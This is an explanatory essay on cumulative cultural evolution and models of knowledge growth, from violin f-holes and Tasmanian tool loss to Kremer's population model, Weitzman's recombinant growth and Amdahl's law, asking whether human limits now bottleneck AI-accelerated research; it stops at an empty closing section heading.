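# Cultural evolution, the growth of knowledge, and whether human limits now hold back innovation

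## What cumulative culture is and what it means for humans to be the bottleneck

Cumulative cultural evolution is the process by which people inherit knowledge, modify it and pass it on, so that it comes to exceed what one person could invent in a lifetime. Anthropologists and psychologists study it to explain how one species came to live in deserts, in rainforest and on Arctic ice. Economists study much of the same process under the name "technological progress" and ask how fast it can happen. Until very recently, the stock of knowledge, meaning everything a population knows and can pass on at a given time, grew through human work alone. People learn what their predecessors found, look for something better, check what they find and teach it to others.

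Whether people set the pace of innovation is a separate question, and forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the answer. If innovation is slow because there are few researchers and each has only one lifetime to learn, machines that do researchers' work could make it much faster. If it is slow because drug trials take years, such machines will change much less. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) starts from two forecasts of rapid progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pictured hundreds of millions of AI agents doing a decade of research in a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected a century of biological progress in five to ten years. Both forecasts rest on assumptions about which steps of research are now held up by people.

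### How culture accumulates

Definitions of cumulative culture vary widely, but Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, found four conditions that all of them share. Someone changes a behaviour or an object, other people learn the change, the change improves performance by some measure, and the sequence repeats so that one improvement follows another. This deliberately parallels Darwinian variation, transmission and selection. Fashions in first names don't qualify, because people pass the names on without improving anything. Meerkat pups learning from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs don't qualify either, because the tradition never develops further.

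The sound holes of the violin meet all four conditions, and their development has been measured. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, traced the holes from the plain circles of tenth-century fiddles to the f-shaped slits of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Air flows mainly at the edge of a hole, so a long thin opening carries more air than a round one of the same area. The change of shape alone roughly doubled the power that the instrument radiates at its lowest resonance. The researchers also measured 470 violins from the workshops of Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri. Over two centuries the f-holes grew about 30 per cent longer and the power rose by about 60 per cent. This is consistent with their model, in which radiated power rises as the hole's airflow capacity raised to the exponent 1.7, since 1.3^1.7 is about 1.56.

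Makers did not need to know any acoustics for this. Nia and colleagues compared the speed of the change with the size of the errors that craftsmen make when they copy an instrument by hand, and found that accidental errors were enough to explain it, provided that makers or buyers favoured the louder results. Some nineteenth-century makers redesigned the instrument from theory. Their versions departed from tradition faster than copying error could explain, and radiated power less efficiently. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, suggests that the preference for loudness arose because concert halls grew and loud instruments sold. The outline of the body has little effect on the sound, and Chitwood (2014), in *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin*, found that makers who imitated one another had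 settled on a handful of shapes. These shapes were passed on without changing in a consistent direction.

This does not prove that the old makers made their changes by accident. A craftsman who lengthened the slits a little on purpose, listened, and kept what he liked would have left the same record. Laboratory experiments address the point more directly by having each volunteer in a chain try to improve on the previous person's result. In one much-discussed version, chains of five people move weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it travel faster down a sloping track. A 2024 review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, reports that solutions can improve along a chain even when nobody in it understands why they work, so long as people copy the successful ones. Others hold that technical reasoning drives the improvement, and *Human socio-technical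 evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) describes how both camps have used versions of the wheel to support their views. The dispute also matters for AI, because if people can build on things they do not understand, they may not need to follow a machine's reasoning to benefit from its discoveries.

### The ratchet and the collective brain

The psychologist Michael Tomasello popularised the comparison of cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. In the ratchet effect, a population keeps each improvement until somebody finds the next. The usual test of whether improvements have built up enough to count as cumulative culture comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who asked whether any single person could have invented the result alone.

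Simple forms of cumulative culture exist in other animals. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, a homing pigeon learned a route and then flew it with a naive partner. The experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird, for five "generations", and the chains ended with shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs. Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, describe wild bighorn sheep that people had moved to unfamiliar country. The sheep at first failed to follow the spring growth uphill, but their descendants recovered the skill over decades.

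But a pigeon's route can only get as short as a straight line. Human culture has no such limit, because people combine separate lines of invention and put old devices to new uses, and some inventions create new problems to solve. The car, for example, created the modern search for better tyres. Cumulative culture need not mean that technologies grow more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) points out that the histories people usually cite show more discoveries, and new devices descending from old ones, but not that each technology grows more complex.

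Since no individual holds all this knowledge, some researchers attribute innovation to populations rather than to gifted people. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, treat it as a property of a connected population of learners. In their account, new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of previously separate ideas, and the rate of innovation depends on how many people one can learn from, how faithfully people copy, and how much their results vary.

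In a model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004, each generation copies its best performer. The copies fall short of the original by α on average, but they vary around that average with a spread β, and a few turn out better than the original. With the distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N learners beats the average learner by β times the natural logarithm of N. So skill rises from one generation to the next when β ln N is greater than α, and falls when it is smaller. If the loss α is five times the spread β, about 150 learners can hold the skill steady. If it is seven times the spread, it takes about 1,100. A technique that is only somewhat harder to copy therefore needs many more people to keep it alive, and a population that shrinks can lose skills it once had. Adding learners also helps less as the population grows, since going from a thousand learners to a million only doubles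 the best learner's advantage over the average.

The evidence mostly agrees with the model. On the islands of Oceania, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. That is a correlation, but experiments also support the model. On sufficiently difficult tasks, groups improved more when each newcomer could learn from several predecessors. When Muthukrishna, Henrich and their co-workers started with experts instead, skill decayed faster and further in the groups with fewer people to learn from.

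More contact between people is not always better. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) uses the electric car as a cautionary example. Electric cars made up more than a third of the cars produced in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, everybody turned to improving the petrol engine, and hardly anyone worked on electric cars for a century.

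### What makes an input a bottleneck

An input is a bottleneck when it limits the pace of the whole process, so that adding more of anything else helps little. For example, a laboratory whose only microscope is in use day and night gains little by hiring more researchers. This happens only when inputs are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Humans are the bottleneck when the scarce input is the number of researchers, their learning time, their reasoning or their checking.

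A bottleneck limits how much a project gains from speeding up the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and machines can speed up 90 weeks of the work but not the other ten. Machines that are ten times faster cut the 90 weeks to nine, so the project takes 19 weeks, a little over five times faster than before. Machines that are a hundred times faster cut the total to 10.9 weeks. Even with infinitely fast machines the project would still take ten weeks, so it can never go more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it in 1967 to computers with many processors. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and N is how many times faster that share goes, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. However large N becomes, this speedup stays below 1/(1 − p).

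Liang applies the law to Amodei's forecast. If about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine execution and 10 per cent is a chain of insights, each dependent on the last, then a century of progress takes about ten years. The 90 per cent is an assumption that nobody has measured, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. Ten years is the slow end of Amodei's range. The fast end, five years, requires a twentyfold speed-up and therefore a routine share of 95 per cent. The maximum speed-up is a hundredfold if the routine share is 99 per cent, but only twofold if it is 50 per cent.

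*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the remaining share is hard to speed up because computation can run in parallel, while human judgement has to take one thing after another. Liang concedes that this argument fails if machines supply the judgement. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a researcher would shorten the time needed for a chain of insights, even if running a thousand copies of it would not. Amdahl's law also assumes that the project is fixed. Researchers with fast machines may instead take on far more routine work in the same time, a point John Gustafson made against Amdahl in 1988. Economists apply the logic of Amdahl's law to whole economies in weak-link models, in which the necessary task that improves most slowly limits the rest.

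### Five human limits

"People are the bottleneck" can refer to at least five different limits, and a machine that relieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

- The number of people. More researchers make more attempts and can hold more of the existing stock between them. Machines could add to the count directly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an analysis of the step from human-level to superhuman AI, calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect.

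- The time needed to learn. A newcomer pays an acquisition cost, the time and effort it takes to learn what exists before adding to it. Mesoudi and Thornton note that in some models this cost rises as culture accumulates, simply because there is more to learn, and slows further accumulation. Part of the cost is hidden. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) observes that much practical know-how never gets into papers, which forces other scientists to work it out again.

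- The difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more effort. Strictly speaking this is a fact about the subject and not about people, but it limits people because the effort has been theirs. *From AGI to ASI* accepts the trend and still expects it to be only a minor friction once artificial researchers are numerous.

- The capacity to check. Somebody has to find out whether a claim is true. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that automated methods often produce hypotheses and claims faster than anyone can examine them independently.

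- The capacity to understand and use. A correct result enlarges the stock of knowledge only if somebody can take it up, teach it and do something with it. This differs from checking, since a computer may confirm a proof that no mathematician can follow.

Research can also be held up by limits that are not human. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme has the budget to make six, and the instrument schedule has room to test only two. Ten times as many proposals might well lead to better candidates, but only two would still be tested. DeBardeleben calls the general pattern the scarcity inversion, in which reasoning becomes abundant and the scarce things are the choice of question, access to the physical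 world, validation, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

In mathematics the same shift happens entirely inside computers. Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, has reduced the effort of validation and removed a critical bottleneck, according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Once machines both search for proofs and verify them, DeBardeleben expects the slow work to include translating results into formal language, having experts review them, and absorbing them into the mathematical record.

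DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents will also get better at choosing and checking, since both take reasoning, and so clear those bottlenecks too. He answers that some things lie outside reasoning. No model can infer a measurement that nobody has made, and authority has to come from an institution. This argument holds for instrument time and accountability, but it gives no reason to think that the number of human researchers, or the years they spend in training, would remain a limit.

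### How to tell whether a limit binds

The most direct evidence that an input is a bottleneck is that output rises when that input alone increases. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in output that a one per cent change in an input causes. A high elasticity for researchers and a low one for computers would suggest that people are the constraint, and the reverse would be evidence against this.

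Outside the laboratory, inputs rarely change one at a time. American patent records from 1880 to 1940, which Henrich and Muthukrishna discuss, show more patents per person in populous counties, and more still in populous counties with a diverse mix of people. But inventive people may have moved to these counties. Winkler and colleagues, who studied the records, therefore also looked at immigration, because famines in Eurasia and new railway routes sent immigrants to some counties and not others for reasons that had little to do with how inventive the counties already were.

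A second sign of a bottleneck is that output does not rise when the other inputs do. Liang cites data that the firm Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 software developers in 1,255 teams. With the AI tools of early to mid 2025, the developers wrote more code, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster. Some step after the writing was holding up the work, though the data do not show which one.

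Another way to find a bottleneck is to ask, as DeBardeleben proposes, which part of an organisation's workflow already produces work faster than the next part can absorb. The resulting queue is easy to observe, but its length is a poor guide to the value of the work in it. If most of the work awaiting review is worthless, doubling the number of reviewers would clear it sooner but add little to knowledge.

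Negative results need the most care, because two inputs can limit output at once. If a laboratory's only microscope and only technician are both busy all day, adding just a second microscope or just a second technician won't increase output. Someone who tested each input separately would conclude that neither mattered, though adding both would double output.

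## Models in which knowledge speeds its own growth, and their tests, 1960s to 2016

The longest record of how fast knowledge accumulates comes from counts of scientific publications. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, did most to establish it. In 1947, while looking after a set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* at home, he stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every 15 years. He went on to count journals, papers and scientists, and published the results in 1963 as *Little Science, Big Science*. According to Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. That means growing by about 5 to 7 per cent a year, and growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential.

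Exponential growth at this speed makes every generation of scientists think that science has only just begun. Suppose that the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years, and that each of them lives another 45 years. Those who entered more than 45 years ago, three doublings back, make up an eighth of the total, so seven-eighths of all the scientists who ever lived are still alive. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the share today at 80 to 90 per cent, and a natural philosopher in 1750 could have claimed much the same.

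Price's main point was that this growth could not continue. The foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of the book, puts past growth at five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in three centuries. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, Price warned that two more orders of magnitude would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He put that limit less than a century away. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or 66 to 100 years at the rates he had measured. He therefore expected science to follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling.

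*Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) dated the start of the trouble to about 1950 and predicted a virtual breakdown between about 1980 and 1995. It allowed for one escape, because science in developing countries still had room to grow and could keep the world total doubling at its usual rate while the richest countries slowed down.

The breakdown Price forecast did not come. Wang and Barabási report that the literature still doubles every 12 years, in the middle of his range, and Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, treat this growth as refuting his forecast. He was wrong about when growth would slow. But doubling every 12 years from 1963 to 2021 is a 28-fold increase, well short of the hundredfold increase at which he expected the world to run out of people. Papers are also a poor measure of knowledge,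 since a field can publish twice as many without learning twice as much, and later evidence suggests that each researcher now adds less.

Price's ceiling was a limit on the number of scientists, because in 1963 every paper needed a scientist to write it. His counts do not explain why growth had been exponential for the previous 250 years.

### When existing knowledge leads to more invention

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, started from the same kind of records, which show exponential growth in poems and musical works as well as in scientific discoveries. They concluded that such growth requires people both to copy their predecessors faithfully and to become more creative as their culture grows.

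A simple equation shows why. Let K be the number of items a population knows, such as poems, recipes or proofs. People create c new items a year and lose a share λ of the old ones, so K changes by c − λK a year. If people create ten items a year and lose 2 per cent, a population that knows 100 items gains ten and loses two. At 400 items it loses eight, and at 500 it loses ten, so the stock stops growing. In general, K settles at c/λ.

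Better teaching, or writing things down, lowers the loss. If the loss is 1 per cent a year, the stock settles at 1,000 items instead of 500, and with no loss it grows by ten items a year for ever. Even that is not exponential growth, because ten items are 1 per cent of a stock of 1,000 but only 0.1 per cent of a stock of 10,000. Even perfect transmission can only preserve what people have created.

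Now suppose that existing items also lead to new ones, at a rate δ, on top of the constant c. The stock then changes by c + (δ − λ)K a year. If δ is 1 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the population still loses old items faster than they lead to new ones, and the stock settles at c/(λ − δ), or 1,000. If δ is instead 5 per cent, the stock grows without limit, at a rate that approaches δ − λ, or 3 per cent a year, and doubles about every 23 years. Growth is exponential only when δ exceeds λ, and c then has little effect on the eventual growth rate, however large it is.

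Other researchers emphasize copying. Lewis and Laland tested the common view that human culture accumulates because people copy so faithfully, using a 2012 model that includes new inventions, refinements and combinations of existing items. The two views are compatible in the equation above, where one percentage point less loss speeds up growth exactly as much as one point more creation. But loss cannot fall below zero, so a population that already copies almost perfectly can make its knowledge grow much faster only by creating more.

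Because the equation holds the number of people fixed, creation can rise in proportion to the stock only if each person invents twice as much whenever the stock doubles, after first learning enough of it to do so. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* obtains an S-shaped curve like Price's from a model in which learning always takes some effort. Growth is easier to explain if the population also grows. In *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, a 2024 model of early hunters, innovation rises with population density while a fixed share of culture disappears over time. At constant density, the stock of culture in that model would level off at some average, as in the example with 500 items, and at a higher density it would level off higher. This leaves open why populations grow.

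### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that populations grow because of technology. He combined two old ideas. The first is that a larger population contains more inventors. An idea takes the same work to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else. So if each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where p is the population and g is research productivity per person.

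The other idea comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so more people on it means less for each, and population rises until income per head falls to the level at which births only replace deaths. Suppose output is technology times population to the power two-thirds, with the remaining power of one-third on land. Income per head is then technology divided by the cube root of population. If technology doubles, income per head doubles at first, then population grows until it is eight times larger and income per head is back where it started. In percentage terms, population grows three times as fast as technology.

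Together these give population a growth rate of 3g × p, so the percentage rate rises as population does. This is hyperbolic growth. Suppose that population grows by half a per cent a year for every billion people alive. Going from half a billion to one billion takes 200 years, and the next three doublings take 100, 50 and 25 years. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Here the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 400 years, and the formula gives an infinite population at a definite date.

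In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted an equation of this kind to past population, without an economic model, and extrapolated it to infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking.

Kremer tested his own model on estimates of world population going back a million years, to *Homo erectus*. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to the longer periods, the slope was nearly the same, but the line accounted for only 62 per cent. By his figures, growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until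 the year 1, by 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and by 2 per cent in the 1960s.

The ancient figures are guesses, but Kremer argues that random errors in them would hide the pattern he found rather than create it, since an estimate that is too low for one period makes growth into the next look too fast. He also finds it more plausible that research requires human activity than that each technology made the next one easier without any role for people. For the second explanation to account for the acceleration in population, a doubling of the level of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and nothing like an eightfold acceleration followed. If Kremer is right, the number of people limited innovation for most of history, because population growth made technology speed up.

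### Regions that the sea cut off

Population and technology feed each other in this account, so a correlation over time cannot establish which one drives the other. A better test needs populations that differ in size for some outside reason and cannot borrow one another's inventions. The end of the ice age created such populations around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer assumed that the regions began with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, and compared them in 1500, just after Columbus.

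| Region | Land (million km²) | People, about 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools like the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

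Those odds are less impressive than they look, because a big landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking whatever the number of inventors. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World, it gave 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia, close to the estimate, but only 0.056 for the Americas, a sixth of the true figure. He calls the assumptions heroic and says that a model this crude fits surprisingly well.

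This does not imply that large countries should be richer today, because the relevant population for countries in contact with one another is their combined population. Kremer points out that Belgium had far fewer people than Zaire but could use what the whole world had invented.

### Why the explosion stopped

In the 1960s the growth of world population peaked at about 2 per cent a year. By the 1980s it had fallen to 1.8 per cent, when the line that fitted the earlier data would have given 2.3. World population passed four billion in the mid-1970s and reached eight billion in 2022, so it took nearly fifty years to double, instead of the 25 or so that the line implied. It has therefore fallen well below the path that would have made it infinite in November 2026.

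Kremer explained the slowdown with a fuller model. His simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, while the fuller one allows for the time families take to grow. When technology grows slowly, population keeps up and income stays near subsistence. As technology grows faster, population falls behind and income per head starts to rise. People have more children as income rises up to a point and fewer beyond it, so population growth declines once income passes that point. In this model, the hyperbolic phase ends because people become rich, not because of hunger or exhausted land.

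The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology itself. In it, each year's new technology depends on the number of people raised to the power ψ and on the existing technology raised to the power φ. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If φ is exactly one, a constant population produces exponential growth, as in the equation with δ above. If φ is below one, the percentage growth rate keeps falling when population is constant, and holding it steady requires a growing population. In that case, technology's long-run growth rate is ψ/(1 − φ) times the population growth rate.

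By combining this with the historical record, Kremer estimated ψ at 1.2 and φ at 0.4. The estimates are rough because he had to assume that technology was growing at a steady 2 per cent a year while the population of the research-intensive countries grew at 1 per cent. They imply that technology grows twice as fast as population, and that its growth would eventually fade away if population stopped growing.

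The two estimates also show how much of the past acceleration came from people. While each doubling of technology supported eight times as many inventors, the additional people more than made up for a φ of only 0.4. Without that increase in inventors, growth slows at the same φ. The link from ideas to people broke, but the estimates give no reason to think that people had become worse at producing ideas.

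Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated a much earlier version of this loop, in which useful knowledge lets an environment support more individuals, larger groups hold more knowledge, and natural selection favours brains that can store it. Fifty groups of ten individuals began with no knowledge and could learn either alone or from others. A runaway expansion like that of human beings happened only under a narrow set of conditions, which Muthukrishna and Henrich list as faithful copying, ancestors who were already good at learning alone, large and well-connected groups, and mating patterns that keep a few individuals from having most of the offspring.

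### More combinations than anyone can test

Population growth can speed up the growth of knowledge, but so can combining old ideas into new ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each successful new variety can be crossed in turn, so the number of possible crosses rises much faster than the number of varieties.

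*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a worked example. A set of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs. Most are worthless (the paper's example is chicken ice cream), but suppose one in a hundred is useful. Testing them all yields 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. These form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. Continuing the same arithmetic gives the following.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful ideas found |
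|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |

The stock grows by 40 per cent in the second round and more than triples in the fifth. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas, so the growth rate rises with the stock. Kremer found the same hyperbolic equation for population. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a random version in which items combine into new ones while others disappear, and calculated the average time it takes for the number of items to become infinite.

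Nothing real does that, and the third column of the table shows why. Researchers would have to test 127,540 pairs in the fifth round, 26 times as many as in the first. If they can test only 5,000 pairs a round, they find 50 useful ideas every round, and the untested pairs pile up. If their capacity to test grows by 3 per cent a year, the number of useful ideas they find grows at the same rate. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to have new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into something usable.

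The number of possible combinations is far larger when people can combine more than two things at a time. One can make about 10³⁰ different mixtures from 100 ingredients. A laboratory that tested a billion mixtures a second would need nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe to test them all. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) builds a growth model that treats the number of possible recipes as practically infinite. In his model, as in Weitzman's, what Jones calls the ability to process combinations limits growth.

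In this account, whether people are the bottleneck depends on what processing involves. When a chemist has to mix and test each compound by hand, the limit is the number of chemists. If machines do the testing, the limit is the number of machines or the time a reaction takes. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, thought that technology able to accumulate and manipulate information outside the human brain was already removing people as bottlenecks to a self-perpetuating explosion of knowledge. By Weitzman's argument, manipulating information removes the limit only where testing consists of handling information. Alloys proposed by a computer, for example, still have to be tested.

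### How a small population loses a skill

The Tasmanians apparently lost technology, whereas in Kremer's basic model a small population advances slowly but never goes backwards. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from before and after the sea cut the island off, but the Tasmanians had stopped making them long before Europeans arrived. Kremer mentions this in a footnote and adds that the islanders probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago, so they gained some technology too. Joseph Henrich's 2004 model is about the losses.

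As the previous section explained, a skill survives in Henrich's model only if the best learner's advantage, β ln N, makes up for the average loss in copying, α. According to *Explaining the Prevalence, Scaling and Variance of Urban Phenomena* (2016), Henrich used an equation by the geneticist George Price (not the Price who counted journals) to separate the gain from choosing a good teacher from the loss in copying.

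Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, give the result as Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N), where z̄ is the average skill, Δz̄ is its change in one generation and ε is a constant of about 0.58. The constant appears because Henrich measures α from the most common copy, which is a little worse than the average copy. Measuring α from the average copy removes the constant and leaves the simpler rule Δz̄ = −α + β ln N.

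Kremer's population figures for 1500 illustrate how separation by sea could have caused Tasmania to lose skills. With 200,000 people, Australia could sustain any skill whose α was less than about 12 times β, provided that everybody could learn from the best person on the continent. For Tasmania's 1,200 to 5,000 people, the limit was between 7 and 8.5 times β. In the model, therefore, a skill between the Australian and Tasmanian limits would survive in Tasmania while the land bridge existed and disappear after it had gone. This loss did not require anyone to become less intelligent or forget anything in particular, only that each generation's best copy be slightly worse than the best of the one before.

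Archaeologists are interested in whole toolkits, but Andersson and Read point out that Henrich's equations describe only how well people perform a single skill of fixed difficulty. To conclude that a shrinking population ends up with simpler tools, one has to assume that it had a range of skills, some so difficult that it could barely maintain them at its original size, and that it would lose these first. If it could easily maintain all its skills, losing half its people would not simplify its tools.

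The model also assumes that a skill remains equally hard to copy however badly people perform it. Andersson and Read find this difficult to imagine. A badly made bone point is usually simpler, and therefore easier to copy. A declining skill might then settle at a level that the smaller population can maintain, so that people make worse points but do not stop making them.

A third assumption is that every learner finds and copies the best performer. Krist Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) explains that this strengthens Henrich's case for loss, because a small population that loses a skill even when everybody learns from the best teacher will certainly lose it when they don't. It adds that the assumption is misleading when the model is used to explain progress, because perfect choice of teachers exaggerates how much a larger population gains. If only half the learners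 find the best performer and the rest copy somebody average, then with the same spread of results the gain from population size halves, and a skill that 150 learners could have maintained needs about 22,000.

Henrich's and Kremer's models also differ in how much each additional person adds to technological growth. In Kremer's model, doubling the population always doubles the rate at which technology grows, while in Henrich's each additional learner helps less than the one before. Kremer's population data fit his own model better. Between the year 1 and 1960, the natural logarithm of world population rose from 19 to 22, while the population's growth rate rose about 36-fold. Henrich's logarithmic rule could match that only if losses had almost exactly cancelled gains throughout antiquity. But the two models describe different things, since people who cannot improve one skill any further may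 still invent others.

### Island toolkits and laboratory groups

Islands are a natural place to test Henrich's model because the sea limits whom people can learn from. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies in Oceania around the time of their first contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts on average. But the effect was far from proportional, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

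The sample is only ten societies, and some islands departed widely from the trend. The Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people and plenty of contact with their neighbours, had 19 kinds of tool, while Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43. Hawaii had more than 15 times as many people as the next largest society, so it influences any line fitted to the data more than the others do. The other nine societies still show the same tendency without it.

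The tendency disappears on the continents. In 2005 Mark Collard and colleagues compared toolkits across hunter-gatherer societies and found that the number and complexity of tools followed the risk of food running short, while population size had no detectable effect. This makes sense if people build elaborate tools where failing to catch something means starvation, and simple ones elsewhere. In their 2010 paper Kline and Boyd answered that such studies had no data on contact between groups. A band of 300 people who trade with thirty other bands can learn from several thousand, so the model should not use band size as its measure of population.

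Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. The results depend on the task. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had chains of volunteers make paper aeroplanes and found that learning from more predecessors did not help. But a good paper aeroplane is easy to copy from one example, and in Henrich's model a few people are enough to sustain an easy skill.

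Three years later Maxime Derex and colleagues used a harder task. Players in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen designed a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net on a computer, and could learn from one another's designs. In larger groups the designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and the group was more likely to keep both the arrowhead and the net. *Nature* ran a commentary titled "Group size determines cultural complexity". Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and co-workers published a similar result in the same year. Over ten laboratory "generations", their volunteers had to reproduce a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, and those who could learn from five predecessors did better than those who could learn from only one. The loss of expert skill mentioned in the previous section occurred in their second task, tying climbers' knots.

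These experiments show that group size can matter for a hard task. They leave open how much it matters for a society, because the largest group had 16 people. Henrich's logarithm gives a reason to generalise, since it implies that going from two people to 16 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 8,000, but the experiments did not test that part of the model. Andersson and Read add that the model treats how well people perform a skill as separate from how complex the skill is, though an experimenter can hardly vary the first without also varying the second.

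### The dispute over population size

In 2016 Vaesen, Collard and two archaeologists, Richard Cosgrove and Wil Roebroeks, published the most direct attack, *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that population size matters in the theory only under implausible conditions. Children in small societies learn a great deal from their parents. If every child learned only from a parent, nobody would be choosing the best of N performers, and population size would drop out of Henrich's equation. They also argued that hunter-gatherer toolkits do not vary with population size, and that the archaeological record, including Tasmania's, doesn't match the timing or pattern the theory predicts.

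Henrich and colleagues, including Boyd, Kline and Derex, replied in the same journal. They argued that people learn first from their parents and then update what they know by watching someone more skilled, so the best performers influence the next generation even where most early teaching takes place at home. They also repeated that the theory concerns the number of people in contact with one another, which a count of a single group does not measure. They therefore took the lack of a correlation in the continental data, which Vaesen's side counted against the theory, to mean that researchers had counted the wrong population.

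The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If what matters is the number of people in contact, which is unknown for most past societies, then almost any toolkit is consistent with some value of that number. Oceania is the exception, because the sea gives at least a rough measure of contact there. Muthukrishna and colleagues later handled the question of parents better, by simulating it instead of arguing about it. In their 2018 simulation, natural selection raises or lowers individuals' initial tendency to learn from people other than their parents, so the model does not have to assume how strong that tendency is.

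Andersson and Read reviewed both sides and judged the claim that population size is the main driver of cultural complexity untenable on the evidence. They accept that it may be one cause among several, along with the environment, how accurately people copy, and deliberate teaching. The island data fit this view. Population accounts for a good deal of the difference between Malekula and Hawaii, but it cannot explain why Yap had more than twice as many kinds of tool as the Trobriands.

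## Models in which learning takes up ever more of a life, 2009 to 2026

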